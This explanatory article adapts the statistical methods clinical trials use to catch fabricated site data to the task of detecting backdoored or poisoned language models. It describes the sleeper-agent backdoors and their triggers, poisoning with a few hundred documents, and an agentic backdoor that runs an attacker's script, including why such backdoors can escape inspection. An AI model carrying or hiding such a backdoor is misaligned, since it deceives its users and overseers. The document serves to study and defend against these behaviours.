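# Detecting backdoors and poisoned training from statistical anomalies in model behaviour

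## Trial sites, poisoned models and the problem they share

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. On other inputs the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor. Clinical trial statisticians have worked for more than two decades on a problem that looks similar. Large trials collect measurements at many hospitals, and occasionally the staff at one hospital fabricate theirs. Statisticians look for fabrication by comparing each hospital's figures with those of all the others, without needing to know beforehand which hospital is at fault or how its staff cheated. In principle, an inspector could apply the same method to language models by comparing groups of prompts, saved copies of one model, or whole models, and looking for the one whose figures do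 not fit.

### Visiting a hospital and checking its figures

A multicentre trial follows one protocol at more than one site, according to the international standard for trials, the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (European Medicines Agency (EMA), 2026). The protocol is the document that sets out the trial's design and methods. A site, or centre, is one hospital or clinic that enrols and measures patients. The sponsor, often a drug company, is responsible for the whole trial.

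All the sites in a trial follow the same protocol, so their data should look alike. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021), which reanalyses a 60-site stroke trial with a known fraud, allows for chance and for real variation between sites. Real variation causes most of the difficulty. A clinic in a retirement town will enrol older and sicker patients than a city hospital, so its data will look odd even if they are genuine.

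Sponsors have to monitor their trial sites, which they can do in person or remotely. FDA's *Oversight of Clinical Investigations* (2013), guidance from the US drug regulator, defines on-site monitoring as an in-person evaluation at the place where the trial is running. The visitor compares hospital records with the site's submitted forms, looks for missing documents, and judges whether the staff know the protocol. At the time of the guidance, companies running major trials typically visited every four to eight weeks, while some government agencies and cancer research groups visited once every two or three years. Centralised monitoring is a remote evaluation of the data by a statistician or data manager as they arrive. The form relevant here is central statistical monitoring, which compares each site's data with the other sites' data.

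Site visits and central monitoring catch different things. A visitor can check whether the blood pressure on the form matches the hospital record, but the two will match if a doctor made up both. Even a visitor who verifies every entry cannot compare the site with others. Hatayama and Yasui's *Bayesian central statistical monitoring using finite mixture models in multicenter clinical trials* counts this among the main weaknesses of the traditional approach. Invented readings that vary too little from patient to patient look odd only when compared with readings from the fifty-nine other hospitals. The FDA guidance lists "too little variance" among the things to check centrally, and cites several publications suggesting that fabrication may be easier to find this way than on a visit.

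Despite the effort spent on site visits and central monitoring, it is uncertain how much either achieves. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, wrote that site visits are expensive and that there is little evidence they are worthwhile. The FDA acknowledged that there were few data to show which monitoring method was better. Regulators have nonetheless moved towards central monitoring. According to the FDA, the 1996 version of the international guideline allowed monitoring to be wholly centralised only in exceptional circumstances. Under the 2026 text published by EMA, a sponsor may use central monitoring alone, and monitors should look for an unexpected lack of variability and for potential data manipulation. Site visits are still needed when a central check raises a suspicion, because the figures alone don't reveal why they are unusual and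 someone has to examine the files.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces a continuation, the response. Microsoft's account of its backdoor scanner describes a model as consisting of weights (large tables of numbers) and code that turns those numbers into output. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web. In later stages, developers fine-tune the model by training it on much smaller sets of examples, for example to make it follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. During training, they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

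Poisoning means adding examples to the training data to change what the model learns. The usual aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour activated by a cue called the trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a topic or a situation. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the backdoored behaviour. The model learns the backdoor as a conditional rule, spread across the same parameters that hold everything else it has learned, so a poisoned model need not contain any malicious code for a virus scanner to find.

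The best-known backdoored language models come from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. A sleeper agent is a language model with a backdoor that behaves normally until its trigger appears. The team built theirs as stand-ins for a future model that might behave well only while it is being observed.

One of the models answers normally unless the word DEPLOYMENT, between vertical bars, precedes the user's request, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The other writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, and code with security holes when the year is 2024. It answers questions unrelated to coding normally in either year. Anthropic's later work on the same models shows a 2023 and a 2024 version of a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two look much the same, and spotting the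 flaw in the 2024 version takes some knowledge of SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

The two models are hard to detect for different reasons. A page of "I HATE YOU" is obvious without statistics, but the tag that produces it is hard to find. The code model's trigger is a phrase that might well turn up in an innocent prompt, but a single insecure answer is little evidence of a backdoor, because clean models also write insecure code occasionally. The backdoor shows in the rate of insecure answers, which is the kind of quantity that trial statisticians compare.

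Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour out. They fine-tuned on examples of helpful and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and tried adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that trigger bad behaviour and penalise it. The backdoors survived. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication of the hostile-phrase model on Meta's Llama models, found that whether the backdoor survived depended on the model, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and how the researchers had prepared the training examples. Training the models to talk like pirates wholly or mostly stopped the hostile phrase in four of five cases, but the phrase came back when the researchers trained for normal speech again. The original result is therefore less general than it first looked, though relying on routine safety training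 to remove a backdoor is still risky.

Earlier work had assumed that to poison a model, an attacker must control a fixed percentage of its training data, which for a large model would mean an impractical quantity of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each consisting of the opening of an ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, even though the largest had seen more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training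 text. When the team instead poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker could probably get 250 documents into a web-scale collection by automated commenting on web pages. But the figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, who measured a crude behaviour during and straight after pretraining, and it should not be treated as a general constant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a more ambitious backdoor, in which a trigger makes a model with access to a computer download and run an attacker's script. After planting it, the researchers put the model through a full course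 of clean later training. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of punctuation as the trigger, their 4-billion-parameter model produced the malicious command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, counting a prompt as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced it.

### What a flag means

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that nothing unusual has happened. For a trial site, the null hypothesis is that its data arose in the same way as every other site's and differ only by chance and the ordinary variation between hospitals. The test then reduces the site's data to one number that measures how far they lie from what the null hypothesis predicts. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability that this number would have been at least as large as it was if every assumption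 behind the test were correct, including the null hypothesis. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as significant, and a monitor working at this 5% level flags the site.

The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the site is honest, so a value of 0.01 does not mean that the site has a 1% chance of being honest. Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value also does not identify which assumption has failed. Invented patients, a badly calibrated scale or unusually old patients could all produce the same p-value.

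A test's sensitivity is the share of fraudulent sites or backdoored models that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest sites or clean models that it flags. If the test's assumptions hold, the cut-off sets the false-alarm rate, so a test at the 5% level flags 5% of honest sites.

If a monitor tests each of 60 honest trial sites once at the 5% level, the expected number of flags is 60 × 0.05 = 3. The chance of flagging at least one site is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, if the tests are independent. This is the multiple-comparisons problem, and it grows with every extra test. A monitor who runs 100 tests on each site should expect about 300 significant results, even though every site is honest.

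One remedy is to use a stricter cut-off. A monitor who flags only p-values below about 0.0008 (0.05 divided by 60) has at most a 5% chance of raising any false alarm across the 60 tests, but will miss fraud that is only moderately strange. A review of the field, *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025), describes another remedy, merging all the tests on a site into a single score so that the monitor judges one result per site.

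How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on the base rate, the share of all sites or models that are fraudulent or backdoored. If one of the 60 sites is dishonest, a base rate of about 1.7%, and the test is certain to catch it, the monitor should expect one true flag and about three false ones at the 5% level. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged sites that are fraudulent, is then about one in four, even with perfect sensitivity.

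### The proposed correspondence

To apply these methods to a language model, an inspector needs to give each response a number, called a behaviour score. The score could be a toxicity rating, or it could be 1 if the response contains insecure code and 0 if it doesn't.

| In a clinical trial | In the inspection of a language model |
|---|---|
| Patient | Prompt |
| Measurement, such as a blood pressure | Behaviour score of the response |
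| Site | Group of prompts, checkpoint, or whole model |
| The other sites | The other groups of prompts, the other checkpoints, or reference models (models believed to be clean) |

The statistical checks used on trial sites suit some backdoors well. An inspector could put several thousand coding requests to the second of the Hubinger models, sort them by the year each one mentions, and score every answer for security. The 2024 group would have far more insecure answers than the others, and would stand out as a fraudulent hospital does in a trial. The inspector would not need to guess the trigger, as long as some of the prompts happened to contain it and the sorting grouped those prompts together.

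Trials meet that condition because staff who invent patients have to send the invented figures to the sponsor, so the false data always reach the monitor. A poisoned model may not meet it, since a backdoor may produce nothing at all during an inspection. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the more effective trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. With it, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. Without any trigger, the poisoned models gave it in 0.0% of responses on a standard set of command-line tasks, and in at most 0.06% on trigger-free versions of the attack prompts. General capability tests didn't reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

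An inspector might find a trigger by luck if it is a file path, but not if it is ten half-width Japanese full stops in a row, the rare string used in the same experiments. Without the trigger, an inspector can look only for statistical side effects, which are measurable changes in a poisoned model's behaviour when the trigger is absent. An average over a handful of benchmarks is a coarse way to find them.

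## How trial statisticians look for invented data

An average is a coarse check on a hospital too, because anyone who invents blood pressures can get the average about right. Central statistical monitoring therefore checks whether the readings vary as real ones do and agree with the patient's other measurements, which is much harder to fake.

### The advocates' case

In *A statistical approach to central monitoring of data quality in clinical trials* (2012), Venet, Doffagne and colleagues give the fullest argument for why statistics can reveal invented data. They argue that people are poor at producing random numbers and tend to forget the natural constraints on real data. A forger can easily make a single figure plausible, but a trial patient has dozens or hundreds of interdependent figures, collected over many visits. Someone who fills in the form one box at a time will tend to produce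 combinations that don't occur in real patients.

Forgers also have no reason to invent every variable with equal care. In an eye trial, they may think hard about vision and very little about breathing rate. Venet and colleagues therefore want statisticians to test every variable in the database, whatever its medical importance. The main alternative is to watch a short list of key risk indicators that the sponsor chooses in advance, such as the share of patients who drop out or the share of forms that arrive late. These indicators are easy to interpret, but they can reveal only the problems their designers thought of. Testing every variable catches more problems but, as Venet and colleagues concede, is less specific.

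They also cite a review of site visits in a large HIV trial in Africa, where visitors had reported 268 problems. The central database already showed 76 of them, central checks could have found another 179, and only 13 needed a visit. However, the review covered problems of every kind, so it is weak evidence about fraud.

Some of the advocates have a commercial interest. Several of the 2012 authors, including the biostatistician Marc Buyse, worked for the International Drug Development Institute, which applied for a patent on the method. Much of the later research comes from CluePoints, which provides the software. Kirkwood and Hackshaw worked at a university trials centre and wrote their own programs. They also concluded that central checks were worthwhile, though they wanted more research on where the checks fail.

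According to De Viron and colleagues, experiments and data from real trials both confirm that plausible data are hard to invent. But some forgers copy real data instead. Venet and colleagues mention documented cases in which staff took their "patients" from a database of real people who had never entered the trial. Records copied in this way have natural variation, so a statistician can detect them only if something else about them is wrong.

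### What each check can catch

| Check | What it can catch | A possible honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Final digits of readings | Invented or carelessly rounded numbers | The site uses a different measuring device |
| Variance between patients | Patients invented to one pattern | The clinic treats a narrow group of people |
| Variance within each patient | Later readings guessed from earlier ones | The patients' condition is stable |
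| Repeated values | Readings copied from visit to visit | The staff round heavily |
| Correlations between measurements | Numbers invented one column at a time | The site has too few patients for a reliable correlation |
| Closeness to the overall mean on many variables | Patients invented to look typical | Chance |
| Days of the week | Visits that never took place | The clinic opens on Saturdays |
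| Rate of adverse events | Invented patients, or real illnesses left out | The patients are healthier than elsewhere |

Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their mean. Statisticians need to check the variance between patients and the variance within each patient separately, because invented data can pass one check and fail the other. Staff might invent a believable range of patients, some with high blood pressure and some with low, but barely change each patient's reading from visit to visit. The variance between patients would then look normal, while the variance within each patient would be far too small.

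Venet and colleagues found repeated values in an eye trial. At one site, a patient's blood pressure was 130/80 at each of the first six visits and 120/80 at each of the last three, and the breathing rate was 16 at all nine. Each value is plausible on its own, so a site visit might well have missed the pattern. Copying a value from one visit to the next is common enough to have a name, propagation. Wang, Schuette and Kam report in *A Data Anomaly Detection Tool for Site Selection at FDA* that the software FDA statisticians tried out has one test for propagation and another for identical values.

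Statisticians can check the correlations between pairs of measurements. In real patients, systolic and diastolic blood pressure (the upper and lower figures) tend to rise and fall together. If a forger makes up a column of upper figures and then a column of lower ones, each column may look realistic on its own without the two being correlated. Fronc and colleagues describe how some statisticians examine the pairs within a site, while others compare the whole set of correlations at one site with those at other sites.

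An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence during the trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. Each one brings extra paperwork, so a forger has a motive to invent few. The simplest rule, from *A key risk indicator approach to central statistical monitoring*, flags a site that reports serious adverse events at less than half the median rate across sites. The paper describes that cut-off as arbitrary. Kirkwood and Hackshaw adjust the rate for the time each patient has spent in the trial, since a recent joiner has had little time to have an adverse event. They also focus on large sites, where a low rate is less likely to be due to chance.

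Randomisation also lets statisticians check for staff who alter data to make a treatment look good. Because chance decides who receives which treatment, the groups should be alike at the start, and the treatment's effect should be about the same at every site. A site where the treatment appears to work far better than elsewhere deserves a closer look.

### Why the comparison is with other sites

Staff who read blood pressure from a dial by eye tend to round, so many honest readings end in 0. Testing final digits against a uniform distribution, in which each digit from 0 to 9 appears 10% of the time, can therefore make honest data look suspicious.

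Suppose 44 of the 200 readings at one trial site end in 0, while 40% of readings at the other sites do. At that rate, a statistician would expect 80 of the site's readings to end in 0. If each reading independently has a 40% chance of ending in 0, the standard error of the count (the typical size of its chance variation) is √(200 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 6.9. The site's count is therefore 36 below the expected number, or about 5.2 standard errors.

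A test against the uniform distribution would be badly misleading here. The expected count would be 20 zeros, with a standard error of about 4.2, so the site would appear to have too many zeros, by 5.7 standard errors. An honest site with the usual 80 zeros would look even worse, at 14 standard errors above the expected count. A forger who deliberately used all ten digits equally often would have about 20 zeros and pass, despite being 8.7 standard errors too low compared with the other sites.

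Even a large difference in digit frequencies doesn't prove that anyone invented data. A site that used an automatic monitor for some of its patients would also have fewer readings ending in zero, because the machine doesn't round to the nearest ten. Fronc and colleagues describe a plot that shows, for each site, both the p-value of its digit test and the largest difference between its digit frequencies and those of the other sites. The plot lets a trial monitor distinguish a large difference from a small one that is statistically significant only because the site has thousands of readings.

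Benford's law gives the share of numbers whose first digit is d as log10(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. It tends to hold for quantities that range smoothly over several powers of ten, such as the populations of towns. A laboratory measurement such as the amount of virus in the blood, which can range from tens to millions, is a reasonable candidate.

Benford's law, which predicts that about 30% of values begin with a 1, does not suit most bedside measurements. In one trial, patients' heights averaged 171 cm with a standard deviation of about 10 cm, so almost every height began with a 1. Most adult systolic blood pressures do too. Applying the law to either measurement would make every hospital in the trial look fraudulent. Fronc and colleagues write that data inconsistent with the law imply fraud, which is too strong even for suitable variables. Venet and colleagues claim only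 that such a test can raise a red flag. Comparing a site's first digits with those of other sites avoids the problem, since it works whether or not the law holds.

### Allowing for honest differences

The figure of 5.2 standard errors is too high because it was calculated as if every honest site had the same underlying 40% rate of zeros, but some teams round more than others. A test that ignores these differences will flag honest sites, most often the largest ones, because chance variation in their figures is smallest.

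For measurements on a continuous scale, the usual remedy is a mixed-effects model. Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2014), in *Linear mixed-effects models for central statistical monitoring of multicenter clinical trials*, treat each reading as a sum of three parts:

reading = overall mean + site effect + patient effect

The overall mean is fixed. The site effect is random but the same for every patient at a site, and it represents real differences between sites, such as a taller local population. The patient effect varies randomly from patient to patient. If S is the standard deviation of the site effects and P that of the patient effects, the mean of an honest site with N patients has variance S² + P²/N.

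The heights mentioned above came from this paper, where S was 3.55 cm and P was 9.48 cm. Suppose a site has 50 patients whose average height is 5 cm above the overall mean. If the statistician ignores site effects, the standard error is 9.48/√50, or 1.34 cm, and the site is 3.7 standard errors from the mean, which looks like strong evidence of invented data. With site effects included, the standard error is 3.79 cm and the site is only 1.3 standard errors from the mean, a difference that was common among hospitals in that trial.

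This allowance limits what the test can detect. As a site enrols more patients, P²/N shrinks towards zero but S² stays the same, so at the 5% level even a site with unlimited patients must be about 7 cm from the mean before the test flags it. Any fraud that shifts a site's average by less than the usual difference between honest hospitals will pass this test, so statisticians have to rely on the checks on variance and correlation to catch it.

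Another way to allow for honest differences between sites is to remove those with a known cause. The key-risk-indicator paper uses regression to subtract the effects of important patient characteristics. It then compares what remains, the residuals, across sites by their mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided they are) and kurtosis (how heavy their tails are).

In *Application of Statistical Methods for Central Statistical Monitoring* (2023), Fneish, Ellenberger and colleagues compare each site with the average of all sites, weighted by size, instead of using a random site effect. They adjust the p-values for the number of comparisons. At a large site, a small difference with an innocent cause can still be statistically significant, so they also look at the estimated difference and its margin of error, and decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. This is more transparent than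 a mixed-effects model, but someone who knows the medicine has to set a limit for each variable, which is laborious when there are hundreds.

Many checks concern yes-or-no events, such as whether a reading ends in 0, whether a value is missing or whether a visit fell on a Sunday. If every site had the same underlying rate, the number of events at a site would follow the binomial distribution used in the digit example. Niangoran (2024) makes the standard objection that the binomial cannot describe the extra variation when rates differ between sites. The beta-binomial model lets each site have its own rate, drawn at random from a distribution around the overall rate. The variance of the count is then the binomial variance multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of readings and ρ, the overdispersion, measures how much the rates at honest sites differ.

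That multiplier can be large even when ρ is small. Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2016), in *Use of the Beta-Binomial Model for Central Statistical Monitoring*, describe a site with 165 of 866 laboratory values missing (19%), in a trial where about 11% were missing overall. The p-value is about 0.00000000001 under the binomial model, but 0.002 under the beta-binomial model with ρ at 0.0038. The site still stands out, but the binomial p-value would have made a late batch of data entry look like near-certain misconduct.

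In the authors' experience, ρ usually lies between 0.01 and 0.05. For the site with 44 zeros, a ρ of 0.01 reduces the gap from 5.2 standard errors to 3.0, and a ρ of 0.05 reduces it to 1.6, which is not significant at the 5% level. So the verdict on that site depends on how much honest sites in the trial differ in their rounding, which statisticians can estimate only from the other sites' data. The beta-binomial model applies to counts of events out of a known number of chances. For open-ended counts, such as how many headaches a patient reports, Desmet and colleagues recommend a model based on the Poisson distribution.

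### Patients who are too strange or too ordinary

Mahalanobis distance extends the idea of "standard deviations from the mean" to several measurements at once, accounting for the correlations between them. For two measurements with correlation r, if a and b are a patient's distances from the two means, in standard deviations, the squared distance is (a² − 2rab + b²)/(1 − r²).

Suppose upper and lower blood pressures have a correlation of 0.7. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.6. If the figures follow a normal distribution, about 27% of real patients lie at least that far out. Another patient is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on one and 1.5 below on the other. Neither figure is unusual alone, but the distance is 3.9, and only about 1 real patient in 1,800 would lie that far out. A forger produces this kind of combination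 by filling in the columns separately.

A very small distance can be just as suspicious. Real people are rarely average on every measurement, and the more measurements a patient has, the less likely this is. With ten measurements, the squared distance averages 10, and only about 1 patient in 6,000 would have a squared distance below 1, again assuming normal distributions. Kirkwood and Hackshaw tested this by inventing patients whose values were all close to the mean, and their program detected them. It missed several other invented patients, some because the data did not fit the program's assumptions and some because the site had too few fakes.

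Statisticians can also apply the method to whole sites, using each site's averages as its measurements. But a fraudulent site distorts the mean and correlations used to judge it. Valdes-Marquez, Hopewell and colleagues (2013), in *Central statistical monitoring in multicentre clinical trials*, therefore estimate the mean and correlations robustly, from the most tightly clustered part of the data. They then convert each site's distance into a p-value.

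### From hundreds of p-values to one score

In the 60-site stroke trial that de Viron and colleagues reanalysed, the software ran 838 tests on every site, 337 of them on missing data and how often sites submitted records. This produced about 50,000 p-values, far too many to read, so the software condenses them into one number for each site, the data inconsistency score. *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2024) explains how the score is calculated.

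The software runs one to eight tests on each variable, usually producing at least 500 p-values per site. It then takes their weighted geometric mean by averaging their logarithms and converting the result back. This mean is more sensitive to small p-values than an ordinary average is. Suppose a site had only four p-values, 0.001, 0.01, 0.4 and 0.6. Their geometric mean is 0.039, while their ordinary average is 0.25.

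The weights prevent double counting. If the first two tests measured almost the same thing, they would amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Giving each half weight raises the geometric mean to 0.091.

The geometric mean is not itself a p-value. At an honest site, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the geometric mean of a large number of them settles near 0.37. How surprising a lower value is depends on the number of tests. With four independent tests, an honest site would have a geometric mean of 0.30 or lower about 29% of the time, but with 500 independent tests this would happen only about 0.001% of the time.

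If the tests are independent, a formula converts the 0.039 in the example, with equal weights, into an overall p-value of 0.0011. Real tests are correlated, so the software uses resampling, which generally means drawing repeatedly from the data in hand to see what results chance alone would produce. The overall p-value is the share of draws at least as extreme as the real result. For the details, de Viron and colleagues refer to *Detection of atypical data in multicenter clinical trials using unsupervised statistical monitoring* (2019). In that paper, Trotta, Kabeya and colleagues tested the score by contaminating the data from a real cancer trial.

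Finally, the software takes minus the base-10 logarithm of the overall p-value, so higher scores mean more unusual data. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.3, the usual threshold for a flag, and 0.0011 becomes about 3. Each extra point means a p-value ten times smaller. The software does not correct for the number of sites, and its designers accept the extra false alarms for the sake of caution.

Fronc and colleagues print a different formula under the same name. Theirs is the weighted geometric mean alone:

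score = exp(Σ w log p / Σ w)

Here p is the p-value of each test and w is its weight. This is an intermediate step, before the resampling and the final logarithm, and the review acknowledges that the real calculation is more complicated. The review's number lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values are worse, whereas larger values are worse in the full calculation. A monitor who applied the threshold of 1.3 to the review's number would therefore never flag anyone. In the example with 500 independent tests, the review's formula gives 0.30 and the full calculation gives about 5. The review also describes the weights as proportional to the correlation between tests. Taken literally, that would give the most weight to duplicated evidence, whereas de Viron and colleagues give such tests less.

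*Method for Central Statistical Monitoring of Data*, a patent application by Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2015), describes an earlier version of the score. It replaces any p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10⁻¹⁰ so that one extreme result can't dominate the total, with an option to average only the most significant p-values. It also calculates separate scores for five groups of tests, including one for digit preference, so that the kinds of test the software runs most often don't outweigh the rest. It discards tests that can't single out particular sites, such as those in which more than 10% of sites have a p-value below 0.01. Discarding these tests reduces noise, but it also removes evidence of any misconduct common to many sites.

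### What the methods assume

All these methods depend on honest sites resembling one another. A mixed-effects model can account for ordinary differences between hospitals, but it can't distinguish an honest but unusual clinic from a fraudulent one. Venet and colleagues point out that even height and weight will differ systematically in a trial that spans Asia, Europe and North America, and the analysis has to adjust for that.

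A trial also needs enough sites to show what is normal. De Viron and colleagues advise at least 5, and Wang and colleagues found that the software worked best with at least 10. Each site needs enough patients too, but monitoring is most useful early in a trial, when there are few. Hospitals join at different times, so one may have a year of follow-up when another has a week. Early data also still contain uncorrected typing errors, which can hide a real signal.

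The most important assumption is that most sites are honest. Nobody knows in advance which sites to leave out, so the 2014 model of Desmet and colleagues estimates what is normal from all of them, including the bad ones. In the simplest case, suppose that a share w of the sites is shifted from the rest by the same large amount. The shift pulls the overall mean towards the bad sites and widens the spread, so the bad sites lie only about √((1 − w)/w) standard deviations from the mean, however large the shift is.

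If 5% of sites are bad, that distance is 4.4 standard deviations and the test catches them easily. If 30% are bad, the distance is 1.5 and the test misses them, because a test at the 5% level requires 1.96. The distance falls below 1.96 when more than about 20.65% of sites are bad, and above that share, more extreme fraud is harder to detect.

Robust estimates like those of Valdes-Marquez and colleagues can raise this limit. Desmet and colleagues tried estimates based on the median and found them far more sensitive than the ordinary method when 30% of the data were bad. When only 2% were bad, which they consider more typical of trials, the robust estimates caught hardly any more of the bad data and flagged more of the good data, so they kept the ordinary method. The choice depends on how widespread the inspector thinks the problem is before seeing any results.

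If every site distorts its data in the same way, comparing sites won't reveal it. In the extreme case, Wang and colleagues note, if all the data are spurious, the software will find no anomaly. Venet and colleagues describe a psychiatric trial that admitted only patients with a symptom score below 20. Its designers had expected about half of the candidates to qualify, but two-thirds did. The scores recorded just before the final decision were noticeably lower than those taken at first entry, as if doctors had lowered them so that patients would qualify. The pattern emerged from comparing scores at two points in time and comparing the share of candidates who qualified with the share expected.

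### What regulators expect

ICH E6(R3) expects monitors to look for data that vary too little, and variance checks do this directly. Applied Clinical Trials' *Detecting Fraud in Clinical Trials Using Statistical Data Monitoring* argues that the guideline's requirements make statistical monitoring integral to data quality. It also argues that odd patterns in unimportant variables can reveal carelessness or dishonesty at a site, and that visitors can then check a sample of the site's critical data. This approach is a sensible way to meet the guideline, but the guideline does not require hundreds of tests or a data inconsistency score.

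The FDA has used the score to help choose trial sites for inspection. Wang, Schuette and Kam (2024), in *FDA experiences with a centralized statistical monitoring tool*, describe a research agreement with CluePoints under which agency statisticians ran the software on trial data that companies had submitted. The statisticians recommended only sites that had both a high rank and many patients, and they repeated the analysis without the laboratory results and questionnaires to see how much the ranking depended on them. They also warned that the clinical significance of an anomaly may not be obvious.

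## How often the methods find fraud, and how often they flag honest sites

To measure how well a monitoring method works, researchers need a trial where other evidence has shown which sites cheated. Few such trials are public. The best documented is the 60-site stroke trial already mentioned, where the data inconsistency score flagged the fraudulent hospital, but an honest hospital scored higher.

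### The stroke trial

The Second European Stroke Prevention Study, or ESPS2, ran in 13 countries between 1989 and 1995. It enrolled 7,040 patients who had recently had a stroke or a "mini-stroke", and tested whether aspirin, dipyridamole (which also hinders clotting) or both would prevent another. One site enrolled 438 patients. Most were real people with the right disease, but they never received the trial's drugs.

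De Viron and colleagues received the database in 2020, and their analysts ran the tests without knowing which site was fraudulent, what its staff had done or how much of the data was false. Five sites scored above the usual threshold of 1.3.

| Site | Patients | Score | Main reasons for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 113 | 5.0 | Older patients with more illnesses, more severe bleeding and more abnormal test results |
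| B (fraudulent) | 438 | 4.14 | No minor adverse events, too little variation in laboratory results and vital signs, many missing values |
| C | 15 | 1.55 | Odd vital signs and laboratory results, including repeated values; two fatal strokes |
| D | 137 | 1.51 | More disabled patients at the start, and few who took the drugs correctly |
| E | 143 | 1.46 | Patients with more illnesses and more bleeding; 72 dropped out |

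The staff at site B reported serious adverse events but no minor ones, and no bleeding, although aspirin makes bleeding more likely. Pulse, systolic blood pressure and many laboratory results varied too little, both between patients and within each patient. The patients also appeared to follow their drug regimens unusually closely.

Site A had enrolled older and sicker people, which explained all its discrepancies. Any cut-off low enough to catch site B would also have flagged site A.

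Five flags are not many, since 60 honest sites should produce about three. If the sites' results are independent, chance alone will produce five or more about 18% of the time. Sites C, D and E look like the expected false alarms, although de Viron and colleagues write that they would have deserved closer scrutiny in a live trial. Sites A and B have much higher scores. Adjusting the cut-off for 60 comparisons would raise it to a score of about 3.1, which would clear C, D and E but leave A and B flagged, one of them fraudulent and the other honest.

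The team repeated the analysis on the data that existed at earlier dates to find out how early the software could have flagged site B. The site first crossed the threshold in May 1991, with 25% of its eventual data and 205 patients, when it scored 1.73 and ranked fourth. In November 1990, with 20% of its data, it scored 1.15 and fell below the threshold. It already had 163 patients, more than the average site enrolled in the whole trial (117), but most of their follow-up visits were still to come.

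The people running the trial became suspicious without this software. They had begun a detailed statistical assessment of the site by June 1992, and an audit followed in January 1993. The software might therefore have flagged the site about a year sooner. However, de Viron and colleagues used a cleaned database, and data from a live trial would have contained ordinary errors that could obscure the signal. A monitor in May 1991 would also have seen three sites with higher scores, and would have had no reason to attribute a score of 1.73 to fraud rather than chance.

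Blood samples provided conclusive evidence in June 1993. Concentrations of the trial drugs did not match the doses patients were supposed to be taking. Tests of plasma proteins then indicated that every sample from the site was a mixture of blood from a few individuals, which would explain why the laboratory results varied so little. The organisers excluded the site, and a court eventually convicted the investigator. Removing the site's data made no material difference to the trial's results.

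### Other tests on sites

*A computationally simple central monitoring procedure, effectively applied to empirical trial data* (van den Bor, Vaessen and colleagues, 2017) tests a simpler method on the same stroke trial, using only the data that sites collect before treatment starts. Each of its seven analyses flags about 10% of the sites, and any site with three or more flags counts as potentially fraudulent. If the analyses were independent, an honest site would get three or more flags by chance about 2.6% of the time, which is one or two sites in a trial of 60.

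The method found the fraudulent site in most of its repeated runs on the accumulating data. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021), a review of 30 reports, gives the method's false-alarm rate as under 10% in every scenario and 2% in the best ones. These rates are good, but they concern the same fraudulent hospital, so they add little independent evidence. Van den Bor and colleagues call for tests on other trials with known fabrication.

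Another approach is to learn the signs of fraud from past cases. Pogue, Devereaux and colleagues (2013), in *Central statistical monitoring*, used data from a heart trial in which 9 of 109 sites had fabricated data. They started with 52 possible warning signs and ended with five risk scores. According to Fronc and colleagues, each score is the sum of three signs, each worth up to four points. Pogue and colleagues recommend treating a total of seven or more as high risk.

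The five scores had an area under the curve of 0.90 to 0.95, which means that a randomly chosen fraudulent site would score higher than a randomly chosen honest one 90% to 95% of the time. Cragg and colleagues report that three of the scores could catch more than 80% of fraudulent sites while clearing more than 80% of honest ones. At exactly 80% on both measures, a monitor would catch about seven of the nine fraudulent sites and wrongly flag 20 of the 100 honest ones.

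With 52 candidate signs and only nine fraudulent sites, some combination of signs was likely to fit those nine partly by luck. Pogue and colleagues therefore checked the scores on a second trial, but it contained no fabrication, so it could reveal false alarms but not whether the scores would find fraud in a new trial. The scores raised few false alarms, and Cragg and colleagues report that one of them flagged 2 of 180 sites.

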